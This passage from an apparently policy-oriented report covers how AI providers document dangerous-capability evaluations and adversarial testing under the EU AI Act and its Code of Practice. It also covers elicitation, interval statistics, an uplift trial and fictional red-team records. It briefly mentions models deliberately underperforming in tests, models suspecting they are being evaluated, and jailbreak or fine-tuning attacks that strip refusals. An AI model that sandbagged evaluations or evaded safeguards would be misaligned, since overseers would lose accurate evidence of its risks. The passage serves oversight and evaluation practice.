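The human times are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler recalculated the figures. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analyst accounted for failed human attempts. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The metric is therefore better for following a trend than for deciding whether a model has crossed the fixed threshold that a risk criterion needs.

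Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon do not represent equal gains in capability. William Fithian examined 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

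Ramez Naam, a commentator, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that time horizons extrapolated from METR's work are 33 times those OpenAI reports for its own internal use, and 41 times Google's, both at 80% success. Because he compares extrapolations with company data, the gap does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, but it is a reason for providers not to translate a benchmark time horizon directly into claims about real work.

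### Fixing the risk criterion in advance

A provider should decide which result would count as too risky before it sees any results. Otherwise it can find a reason to accept whatever score it gets. Measure 4.1 of the Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

The rule leaves a gap because signatories set out their tiers in the Safety and Security Framework, which they must approve two weeks before release, and by then the main tests may be over. A company could see a high score, place the next tier just above it, and still meet the requirement of an unreached tier, at least on paper. A dated record of the criterion, written before the first scored run, is easy to produce and is evidence that this did not happen.

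The provider also needs to justify the threshold. A figure of 50% means little unless the provider can say what a model that solves half of the tasks could do for the attacker in the scenario. One way to work this out is to compare the model with human specialists on the same tasks.

Signatories must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that they failed to elicit the model's best performance. A statistical interval around the score reflects the limited number of tasks and would be just as narrow if the team had given the model broken tools, so it does not provide this margin.

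### Elicitation, staff and time

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill, or because the prompt was confusing, a tool crashed or its training made it refuse. Treating all these failures as inability is called under-elicitation, and it makes a model look safer than it is.

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires providers to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that an evaluation understates the model's capabilities and the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. These techniques include more computing time, better tools, prompt engineering and fine-tuning. At a minimum, the provider must elicit the model's capabilities as well as the misusers in its risk scenario could, and must test the model under its expected conditions of use, including the tools in planned products. If similar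 models already run in products such as coding agents, the provider must also test for that use unless it can rule out a similar use of its own model.

Under the first comparison, a provider whose scenario assumes only a lone amateur has less to match than one whose scenario assumes an organised group, so it could make its own testing easier by describing weak attackers. For a more demanding reference point, it could use the definition of "non-state external threats" from the Code's security rules, which describes the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

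Elicitation can also lead a team to overstate a model's capabilities. If the team repeatedly adjusts its prompts on the tasks it later scores, it fits the prompts to those tasks, and the model may do worse on others. Adjusting the prompts on separate practice tasks avoids this problem. The NAAIMES guidance recommends recording each round of changes, with the reason and the effect on results. The record also helps an official, because scores that were still rising in the last round suggest that the team stopped too early.

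Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams need expertise in both testing and the risk itself, for example three years of relevant work. They also need adequate computing power, engineers who can find faults that lower the scores, and access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals do not hide its abilities.

Evaluation teams also need time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and methods. This is an example rather than a fixed minimum, and a team reusing a familiar test could defend a shorter period. A company can also test several risks in parallel. If the final version of a model is ready only ten days before release, the team cannot test that version for 20 business days. The documentation should then identify the earlier version it tested and explain why later training is unlikely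 to have changed the result.

### Identifying limitations

A provider can satisfy the "methodology" requirement by listing the checks it ran. The Code's glossary suggests several, including preventing test data from entering the training data, repeating tests under different conditions, inspecting the model's outputs in detail and documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. Mougan and colleagues ask whether a test is realistic, sensitive enough to detect changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. A team could organise its checks around these four questions.

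For each limitation of an evaluation, the provider should say whether it probably makes the model look more or less dangerous. For example, leaked test questions raise a score and faulty tools lower it, so an official who knows only that both problems exist cannot tell which way to correct the result.

### A worked entry

UK AISI noted that participants in a network discussion disagreed on how flexible templates for evaluation reports should be. The following fictional entry is for the model released on 1 March 2027 in the earlier example.

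| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A criminal group with programming skills, but no specialist in finding software flaws, uses the model to attack open-source server software. |
| Test | 100 private tasks, with at most two from the same software project. Each contains one real flaw that became public after the model's training data ended. The model receives the source code but no hint about the flaw. |
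| Scoring | The model solves a task if at least one of five attempts produces a working attack. A program checks every attempt, and a person reviews all successes and 50 failures. |
| Metric | Share of the 100 tasks solved, with a 95% Wilson interval. |
| Risk criterion | The upper end of the interval must stay below 50%. The safety lead recorded this on 8 January 2027, before the first scored run. Professional security testers had solved 50 of the tasks, with two working days for each. |
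| Elicitation | The team used a version without refusal training, gave it a command line and debugging tools, and adjusted prompts on 30 separate practice tasks. It logged each change. |
| Resources | Five people for 25 business days. |
| Search for limitations | The team looked for the flaws in the training data, read failed attempts for tool faults and refusals, and reran 20 tasks with twice the computing time. |
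| Known limitations | The tasks contain no defenders who could notice an attack (may overstate the risk). The model works without human help, which the group would provide (may understate it). The human baseline is itself uncertain. |

The criterion is stricter than a simple 50% limit. With this kind of interval, the upper end stays below 50% only if the share of tasks solved is less than 0.5 − 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of tasks. For 100 tasks this gives 0.402, so the model passes with 40 solved tasks and fails with 41. The most it could solve and still pass would be 7 of 25 tasks (28%) or 180 of 400 (45%). Because the permitted share rises with the number of tasks, the provider has a good incentive to run a larger test.

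The entry has to name the type of interval because the choice can determine whether the model passes. With the more conservative Clopper-Pearson method, the upper end of the interval for 40 solved tasks is slightly above 50%, so the same model would fail. A provider that didn't specify the method could choose one after seeing the score.

The criterion as written does not allow for under-elicitation. A model that solved 36 tasks would pass, even if better tools would have raised that by a quarter to 45, a failing result. A signatory would need a lower threshold, or separate evidence that more elicitation would have changed little, such as the rerun with twice the computing time.

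### Whether this much detail is proportionate

A provider could object that writing such entries for every test takes skilled staff away from testing. EU law gives the objection some weight, because the principle of proportionality limits what a regulator can demand. The *Science* paper by Mougan and colleagues is the most relevant attempt to apply that principle here. Half of its 22 authors work for the AI Office or the Joint Research Centre, but they write in a personal capacity, and the Commission's notice on the paper, Knowledge4Policy's *New paper in Science* (2026), makes clear that the paper does not commit the AI Office.

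The paper takes the three legal steps in turn. An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. It is necessary if no less burdensome evaluation is as informative. Its burden must also not clearly outweigh its benefit, given the model's risk and the provider's size. The paper discusses which tests a regulator may require, not how fully providers must describe them. Its reasoning still bears on the objection, because comparing the value and burden of two tests requires a description of both. To defend a less burdensome test on grounds of proportionality, a provider needs the details that it might call excessive.

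Most of the fictional entry also takes little work to write, because it records the tasks, scoring rule and prompts that the team had to choose anyway. The human baseline, the practice tasks and the reading of failed attempts take a lot of work, but that work is part of testing well. An objection to it is therefore an objection to Article 55 or the Code.

The objection is stronger for minor tests. Under the Code, lighter tests during development need not meet the standards of Appendix 3, and a recital allows less detail where the risk is lower. A few lines could be enough for a screening test that the model clearly failed, with full entries for the tests that the release decision depends on. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), offers the workable standard of giving enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use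 the results. Even a short entry should describe the elicitation, because a model can fail a screening test when the team puts too little effort into eliciting its abilities, and the provider would then stop testing too early.

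## Reporting results so that they can be checked

Item 1 of Section 2 requires "evaluation results" but does not define them. "The model passed" and "the model solved 38 of 100 tasks" are both results, but an official could check neither without knowing how many runs the team made, what help the model had and how the team decided whether an answer was correct. Annex XI does not explicitly tell the provider to supply these facts, but the Code of Practice lists most of them.

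### What the Code adds

Measure 7.3(1) of the European Commission's Code sets out what a signatory must tell the AI Office about its tests in the Model Report:

- Point (e) covers all results that help to explain the systemic risks. The signatory must describe how it ran and scored each test, what the tasks were and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also compare the scores with human baselines where applicable, across versions of the model and across test settings.
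- Point (f) requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any individual record that materially affects the understanding of a risk.
- Point (g) covers the access and resources that internal and external testers had. External testers may send this information to the AI Office themselves.

These points apply to the Model Report, not to Section 2 documentation. But a signatory that has collected the facts for the report has no good reason to leave them out of the documentation. A company that has not signed can use the three points as a checklist.

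Because point (e) covers "all" relevant results, a signatory cannot report only its most reassuring run. But it still decides which results are relevant, and many runs, such as those that crash, are not worth reporting. NAAIMES, the network of government AI institutes, recommends labelling every log with the purpose of the run, for example debugging, development or final test. The labels let an official count the final runs and ask about any that the signatory did not report.

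Five random samples may not reveal a common fault. If a faulty tool spoils a tenth of the attempts in a test, the chance that none of the five samples shows the fault is 0.9^5, or 59%. An official would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Under point (f), the signatory must provide a "sufficiently large number" of further samples if the AI Office asks. The provider should also record how it drew the samples, so that an official can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody picked them by hand.

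A useful statement of access can be very short. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio reported that it had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological content filter switched off. An official can tell from this that the filter did not cause any wrong answers and that SecureBio had about six business days for testing. That is far less than the 20 business days in the Code, but SecureBio was using tests it already had.

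### Evidence of a sound result

The Code requires evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour", which it divides into three properties. Its glossary gives examples of evidence for each.

| Property | Meaning | Evidence the Code accepts | In the fictional cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is accurate within the test setting and free of flaws in method | Large enough samples, measures of significance and statistical power, control of confounding factors, blind labelling, reruns with varied prompts and safeguards | 100 tasks, human review of all successes and 50 failures, a rerun of 20 tasks with more computing time |
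| External validity | The result is a sound guide to how the model behaves outside the test | A record of the test environment, its variety and its differences from the real world | At most two tasks from one software project, and a note that the tasks contain no defenders |
| Reproducibility | Others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | Peer review, reproduction by an independent third party, secure release of data and code to the AI Office, use of public tools and standards | Nothing yet, because the tasks are private |

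The provider would have to fill the gap shown in the last cell, either by giving the AI Office the tasks and code or by having an outside team repeat the run.

A result can be reproducible but wrong. For example, if a test program cuts off every attempt too early, anyone who repeats the test will get the same low score. Reproducing a result depends on details that teams easily lose. NAAIMES recommends recording the model version, the hosting company, the exact version of the test code and all settings. It includes the host because different hosts can serve the same model with different capabilities. Outputs vary somewhat even when the team sets the model's randomness to zero, so an official should expect a repeated score to fall within a statistical margin of the original, not to match it exactly.

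### Two runs of the fictional test

Before testing, the provider in the fictional example set its risk criterion, which requires the upper end of the 95% interval to stay below 50%. Suppose the model solves 38 of the 100 tasks in the first run. The 95% Wilson interval is then 29% to 48%, so the model meets the criterion.

The team then does its planned checks. It reads failed attempts and finds that many ended because the model ran out of computing time. The team reruns 20 tasks with twice the time, and the model solves several it had failed. The team therefore doubles the limit for all 100 tasks and repeats the run. This time the model solves 52 tasks, the interval runs from 42% to 62%, and the model fails the criterion.

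| Line in the documentation | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 26 January 2027 | 9 February 2027 |
| Computing time per attempt | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Unsolved tasks where the model ran out of time | 31 of 62 | 9 of 48 |
| Tasks solved | 38 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
| 95% Wilson interval | 29% to 48% | 42% to 62% |
| Criterion | Met | Not met |
| Professional testers, two working days per task | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
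| Provider's previous model, same settings | 17 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

If the provider documents only the first run and leaves out the two lines about time, every remaining statement is true, the interval is correct, and the model passes. Omitting the second run would breach the duty to report all results, but an official cannot tell that a run is missing if nobody mentions it. The missing line on elicitation would have prompted the official to ask a question, because it shows that half of the failures might be due to the time limit.

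Such omissions are common in research on AI agents. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) covers 102 evaluations. In 79, the evaluators counted running out of budget as ordinary failure, and in 90 they did not state whether the agent knew its budget. The paper recommends separately reporting the share of attempts that exhaust the budget.

The two intervals overlap between 42% and 48%, but overlap is a poor test of whether the runs differ, because both used the same tasks. It is better to compare the results task by task. Suppose the second run solved 16 tasks that the first had failed, and failed 2 that the first had solved. If the extra time made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time.

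The provider's better objection is that adjusting the set-up on the scored tasks can inflate the score. To prevent this, NAAIMES recommends three separate sets of tasks: a handful for exploration, a larger set for tuning, and a final set that nobody looks at until tuning is complete. In the fictional test, the team read failed attempts on the scored tasks before it changed the limit, so the second score may be inflated, and the provider should state this in the documentation. The provider should still base its conclusion on the higher score unless a run on fresh tasks shows that it is inflated, because the test is meant to avoid missing a dangerous ability.

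### Why repeated attempts are not separate results

The fictional test counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds, so the first run consists of 500 attempts but only 100 results. If the model solved each of the 38 tasks just once, it succeeded in 38 of 500 attempts, or 7.6%. If it solved them every time, it succeeded in 190 attempts, or 38%. A provider that wanted the model to look weak could truthfully report the share of successful attempts instead of the share of solved tasks.

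*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates three measures: the average success rate of a single attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k), and the chance that all k succeed (pass^k). Pass@k is the relevant measure for an attacker who can retry unnoticed. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, so the provider should state both the measure and the number of attempts.

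Suppose instead that the team makes ten attempts at each of the 100 tasks and reports an average success rate of 38%. Treating these as 1,000 independent results gives an interval from 35% to 41%, which looks far more precise than the earlier 29% to 48%. Most of that precision is false, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average as

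(τ² + w/N) / M

where M is the number of tasks and N the number of attempts at each. The term τ² measures how much the chance of success varies from task to task, and w is the average variance between attempts at the same task. Extra attempts reduce only w/N, and only extra tasks reduce the part that comes from τ². If the model always solved the same 38 tasks and never solved the others, w would be zero. Ten attempts per task would then be worth no more than one, and the correct interval would again be 29% to 48%.

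Real models fall between these extremes. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that do office work, the correlation between attempts at the same task was 0.48. With that correlation, the 1,000 attempts would give about as much information as 188 independent ones, and the interval would be roughly 31% to 45%. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a study with 15 tasks and five repetitions of each, reports that intervals calculated from attempts are typically about 1.5 times too narrow.

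Both studies use the same remedy, a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks. A program repeatedly draws tasks at random, takes all the attempts at each one, and calculates the average. The spread of these averages gives the interval. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends a simpler method, which is to calculate one average per task and treat those averages as the data.

The correct interval also depends on whether it describes a rerun on the same tasks or performance on new ones. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports running a small coding model eight times on each of 128 tasks, in two sessions of 512 runs. The model solved 83 tasks in none of the eight runs and 10 in all of them, so results varied between runs on only 35. The paper estimates that a session's total would have a standard deviation of about 1.0 percentage point if the session were repeated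 on the same tasks. The usual formula for 512 independent runs gives 1.75 points. Treating runs as independent therefore overstates the uncertainty about a rerun, even though it understates the uncertainty about new tasks.

NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Executive Gov explains that benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. A risk assessment needs generalized accuracy, because attackers will choose software that is not in the test. Even a correctly calculated interval for generalized accuracy assumes that the test tasks resemble a random draw from the broader population, and Milletarì and Kundu warn that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

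### A real study: novices in a laboratory

Statistical reporting matters just as much in human uplift studies, where the test subjects are people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

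Participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each participant was in.

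| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, only those who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Typical task, from a statistical model chosen after the results were known | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

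The first row shows no significant difference, but only nine people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. They calculated that, with success this rare, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

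It would be easy to misreport this trial in either direction. "AI models do not help novices with laboratory biology" ignores an interval that includes a more than twofold increase. "AI makes novices 1.4 times as successful" drops the main outcome and presents a later analysis, whose interval includes no effect at all, as the finding. A faithful summary for a provider's documentation could read:

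In a randomised trial of 153 novices in summer 2025, 5.2% of those with leading AI models and 6.6% of those with only the internet completed three core laboratory tasks (ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). Nine people succeeded in total, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds. The AI group progressed further on most intermediate steps. A later analysis estimated a 1.4-fold gain from the AI models on a typical task (0.74 to 2.62). The trial did not cover later models, highly trained users or obtaining materials.

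*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, correctly reports that the trial found no significant effect and modest intermediate gains, but it omits the interval and the number of successes. It also discusses the trial alongside a 2026 study of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A provider that cited only one of the two studies would mislead readers, because the results differ so much between computer-based and laboratory work.

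Hong and colleagues also disclosed changes that readers might question. After the study, but before they knew which participants were in which group, they lowered the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original value, because the small amounts of DNA they had supplied made the original threshold unrealistic. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to so few successes. Their statistical plan and code are public, so others can check whether either change affected the outcome.

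The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial, and staff at several AI companies helped design it. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design. They also warn that the results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. A provider releasing a model in 2027 can cite the trial as a method or a point of comparison, but not as evidence of what the new model can do.

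### Reporting standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, written in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and one point for meeting the fuller version. The paper also includes example texts and a three-page template. McCaslin and colleagues think most of the standard would carry over to cybersecurity and other areas.

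STREAM and Measure 7.3 overlap, but each requires information that the other does not.

| Subject | Code, Measure 7.3 | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical uncertainty | No requirement in point (e) | An interval or similar measure, with the number of runs |
| Meaning of a score | Separate, in the risk criteria of the company's Framework | Scores that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether the evaluator set them in advance |
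| Human baseline | Comparison where applicable | Number, qualifications and recruitment of participants, and their scores with uncertainty, or a reason for having no baseline |
| Examples | Five random samples per evaluation, more on request | One test item with an answer, and whether it is typical |
| Grading | How the evaluator scored the test | Who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
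| Interpretation | Separate, in Measure 7.2 | What would falsify the conclusions, how long staff had to interpret the results, and notable disagreements |

The first row is the most important. A signatory could meet the literal wording of point (e) without giving any interval, but this would be hard to defend because the Code also requires internal validity. A provider that fills in the STREAM template and adds the random samples and access statement required by the Code would cover both lists.

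McCaslin and colleagues assess only how a test is reported, so a provider can meet every criterion with a poor test if its description lets readers see that the test is poor. Their standard also considers only what is in the report itself. A provider that uses a public benchmark must therefore repeat the human baseline from the original paper. That rule would suit the Section 2 documentation too, because officials would not have to search for figures elsewhere.

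The criterion requires an uncertainty interval but does not specify whether it should reflect variation between runs or the choice of questions, so a provider should state which one it used. In one of the example texts, a fictional model scores 47.3% over ten full runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. This interval seems to reflect variation between runs, because its width is about what the stated spread between runs (8.2 points) would produce. If the test had 48 questions, as in another of the examples, and each answer were simply right or wrong, the uncertainty from the choice of questions would be about 14 points either way.

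Government institutes have agreed on broader principles. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the network think evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, state uncertainties explicitly and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. The network's more detailed guidance recommends keeping full logs, including those of any AI model that graded the answers, and reporting any sign in the transcripts that the evaluated model suspected it was being tested. NIST is drafting its own guidance, and sought comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until 31 March 2026. All of this is voluntary, and the network's guidance does not cover uplift studies or the interpretation of results.

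The network also recommends preregistration, in which a team approves its experiments and a draft of the results report before getting access to the model. This would be an easy safeguard for Section 2 documentation. If the fictional provider had drawn up its results table in January with a row for computing time, someone would have had to leave that row blank or delete it.

### Withholding dangerous details

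Random samples from a biology test may include instructions that would help someone make a weapon, and published test questions can leak into training data. UK AISI reports that Canada's AI safety institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators openly explain a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive data sets and techniques for breaking safeguards.

McCaslin and colleagues propose two ways to handle sensitive details in a public report. The developer can black out parts of an example, such as the name of a pathogen and the steps of a protocol, while leaving enough to show how hard the task is. It can also give the full details to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report. The statement should specify what the party had access to and what it did, because "We reviewed the elicitation methods" could mean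 that it read a summary or that it repeated the test.

These methods are for public documents. Signatories may remove sensitive details from the published summary of the Model Report, but they cannot withhold the five samples from the AI Office just because they are dangerous, since only national security law justifies redacting the report itself. They can still limit the number of copies, for example by keeping hazardous samples in a separate file with restricted access and referring to them by number in the main text. To show that a result is reproducible, they can have an independent party repeat the test. This counts as evidence under the Code and may avoid the need to transfer the test data.

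National security law probably matters most for nuclear and radiological risks, where a realistic test may involve classified information and the provider may have to use a substitute task. Officials may therefore have the least direct evidence on some of the most severe risks, so the provider should explain how closely the substitute matches the real task.

Most of the information an official needs to check a result would not help an attacker. This includes the number of tasks and attempts, the time limit, the number of runs and the interval, so a provider that omits them on safety grounds has a weak case. Instructions for defeating a model's safeguards could help an attacker. Under STREAM, a developer may leave these out of its public report if it has shared them with at least one third party.

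## Documenting adversarial testing

The fictional model from the cyber test failed its risk criterion on the second run, when it solved 52 of 100 tasks. Under Measure 4.2 of the European Commission's Code, a signatory may release such a model only after adding safeguards and judging the remaining risk acceptable. The provider therefore has to use adversarial testing to find out how easily an attacker could get past those safeguards.

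### Measures and findings

Item 2 in Section 2 of *Annex XI* requires a detailed description of "the measures put in place for the purpose of conducting" adversarial testing. These measures are the arrangements for the tests, such as recruiting testers, giving them access and setting a budget. Item 2 does not mention the tests' findings. Its second half covers changes to the model itself, including alignment and fine-tuning.

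On a narrow reading of Annex XI, a provider could comply by describing only its five-person internal team, the two firms it hired, its automated attack software and its weekly meetings with the engineers who fix problems. An official could read a long, accurate description of these and still not know how many attacks succeeded or how quickly, how harmful the resulting outputs were, or which weaknesses remained at release.

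The narrow reading may be right about item 2, but a provider must still document the findings under item 1. That item requires "evaluation results", and Article 55(1)(a) of the Act treats adversarial testing as part of model evaluation. A provider might object that this makes the separate item on adversarial testing redundant, but the two items are more naturally read as covering different information about the same tests, with the results in item 1 and the arrangements in item 2.

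Article 55(1)(a) also requires the provider to document adversarial testing, with the aim of identifying and mitigating systemic risks. Documentation that omitted the successful attacks or the fixes would not serve that aim. However, the Article does not specify that this documentation belongs in the Annex XI file. A company that has not signed the Code could keep its findings in internal records and disclose them only when it receives a request for information.

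Signatories to the Code have less room to do this. Measure 3.2 lists red teaming among the methods of model evaluation, and Measure 10.1 requires them to describe evaluations in detail, "including their results". The simplest solution for any provider is to write one record of each testing campaign and refer to it under both items.

### How thoroughly to test the safeguards

Under Appendix 3.3 of the Code, the breadth and depth of safeguard testing depend on how much the provider relies on the safeguards. Light testing is enough if a model is too weak to help an attacker even without them. The fictional provider needs broader and deeper testing because its case for release now relies almost entirely on refusal training and filters.

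Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques and test "under adversarial pressure". They have to consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got round them, switched them off or subverted them, and how likely the safeguards are to become more or less effective. Attackers share new methods after a release, so a test that finds no problems in February may be out of date by June. The provider should record when it will test again and what would make it test sooner.

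The right tests also depend on how the provider releases the model. Appendix 3.3 gives fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains the model further to remove its refusals, as an example of adversarial pressure. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can do this, and can also run the model without the provider's input and output filters. A provider that publishes weights therefore learns little from testing the model behind its own filters, and needs to know how much effort it takes to remove the refusals.

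The Model Report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when the team has fully elicited the model's abilities. For the fictional model, the provider could run the same 100 tasks on the release version, with every safeguard on, and then let testers try to recover the lost performance. If the score fell from 52 to 3 and the testers brought it back to 45, the provider would know that the safeguards stop ordinary users but do little against determined ones.

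### What to record

The following entry continues the fictional example. It describes the attacks only in general terms, and the provider would keep the details in a separate file with restricted access.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Whether a user can get substantial help with any of 12 prohibited cyber tasks. |
| Success rule | Two reviewers with security experience grade each output separately. An attempt succeeds if both judge that the output would materially help an attacker. |
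| Testers | Four professional security testers from an outside firm, each with at least three years of relevant work. |
| Independence | The firm has no other contract with the provider. This one is worth 6% of its annual revenue, and the fee does not depend on the findings. One tester worked for the provider until 2024. |
| Version | Release candidate 3, with refusal training and all filters on. |
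| Access | The same interface as a paying customer, plus a written description of the filters. |
| Effort | 600 hours over 20 business days, from 25 January to 19 February 2027. |
| Stopping rule | The testers use all 600 hours, whatever they find. The provider set this rule before testing began. |
| Findings | 21 of 1,400 attempts succeeded, by three methods. The first success took 41 hours. Method A worked on 9 of the 12 tasks. |
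| Fixes | Further refusal training against methods A and B produced candidate 4. Method C works on one task and remains unfixed. |
| Retest | From 24 to 26 February, two of the testers made 60 new attempts on candidate 4, using variants of methods A and B. None succeeded. |

The provider has to name the version it tested because a team measuring what the model can do should use the version with the fewest safeguards, while a team testing the safeguards needs them switched on. If the file refers only to "the model", an official cannot tell whether the test measured the model's capabilities or its safeguards. The fixes also created a new version, so the results for candidate 3 no longer exactly describe the version the public will use.

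Readers need to know the testers' hours and access to judge how much a lack of findings means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that external evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their evaluations less rigorous. They add that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. The first success against the fictional model took 41 hours, so the four testers would probably have missed all three methods if they had spent only one day on it, or about 30 hours between them.

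Without a stopping rule, a provider could end the campaign at a convenient moment. Testers who stop at the first successful attack cannot say how many other weaknesses exist.

The five random samples in the Model Report are a poor substitute for a list of the findings. With 21 successes in 1,400 attempts, there is about a 93% chance that the samples include no successful attack. A signatory must therefore supply the successful attacks separately, because these records materially affect the understanding of the risk.

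### What 60 failed attacks can prove

All 60 attempts in the last row's retest failed, but with 95% confidence this rules out only success rates above about 4.9%. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance that all 60 fail is (1 − p)^60, which is 5% when p is about 4.9%.

An attacker can usually try more than once, and at a success rate of 4.9%, 100 tries give a 99.3% chance of at least one success. If all n test attempts fail, the upper limit on the chance that an attacker succeeds within k tries is 1 − 0.05^(k/n).

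| Test attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 4.9% |

To bring the last figure below 5%, testers need roughly 58 failed attempts for each attempt they expect the attacker to make. Few human teams can manage that, which is one reason to add automated attacks.

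These are upper limits, and the true success rate after the fix could be close to zero. A provider may be able to show that an attacker would not get 100 tries, for example because the provider suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests. It should then document how often the suspensions work, since an attacker can open several accounts.

The limits can also be too low, because red-teaming attempts are rarely independent. If the 60 attempts were ten variants of each of six ideas, and the variants of an idea always succeeded or failed together, the evidence would amount to six attempts and the upper limit would be 39%. The record should therefore include the number of distinct approaches as well as the number of attempts.

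Repeated rounds of fixing and retesting can also make an ineffective fix look successful. Suppose the true success rate is 4.9% and none of the provider's fixes has any effect. Each retest of 60 attempts still has a 5% chance of coming out clean, so after five rounds the chance of at least one clean retest is 23%. A provider that reported only the last round would present a chance result as a successful fix, so it should list every round.

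The calculation also covers only the kinds of attack the testers tried. Method C needs no such estimate because the provider knows it works, and if someone publishes it, attackers can use it directly. The provider therefore has to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and should not substitute 60 clean attempts against methods A and B for that explanation.

### Two public examples

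OpenAI's public system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, reports internal and external testing for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. The company fixes the weaknesses that testers find and checks that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods no longer work. It also ran new rounds of attacks with its latest automated attackers. Most of this describes measures, which is the kind of information item 2 requires.

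In a separate post about the model's safeguards, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a user who made 20 attempts would still have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attacks are more complicated than this, and a response that is not a refusal may still be useless to an attacker. Refusals are also not the only barrier, because OpenAI monitors high-risk users across conversations.

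An official reading that figure in Section 2 documentation would need to know how many requests were used, what counted as a refusal and where the requests came from. The source matters most when a company has trained the new model to resist attacks. OpenAI also tested Astra on difficult requests drawn from real use and from human red teaming. These requests are realistic, but if the training included similar ones, the score would overstate how well the model resists new attacks.

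In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says it changed its multi-turn evaluations, in which testers pursue a harmful aim over a whole conversation, to keep up with new threats and attacker behaviour. Companies have to update their tests because old attacks become too easy to resist, but they then can't compare the results with those of earlier models unless they run the new tests on those models too. Anthropic judged Sonnet 5 broadly comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6. A provider making such a judgement in its documentation should state which version of the tests it ran on each model.

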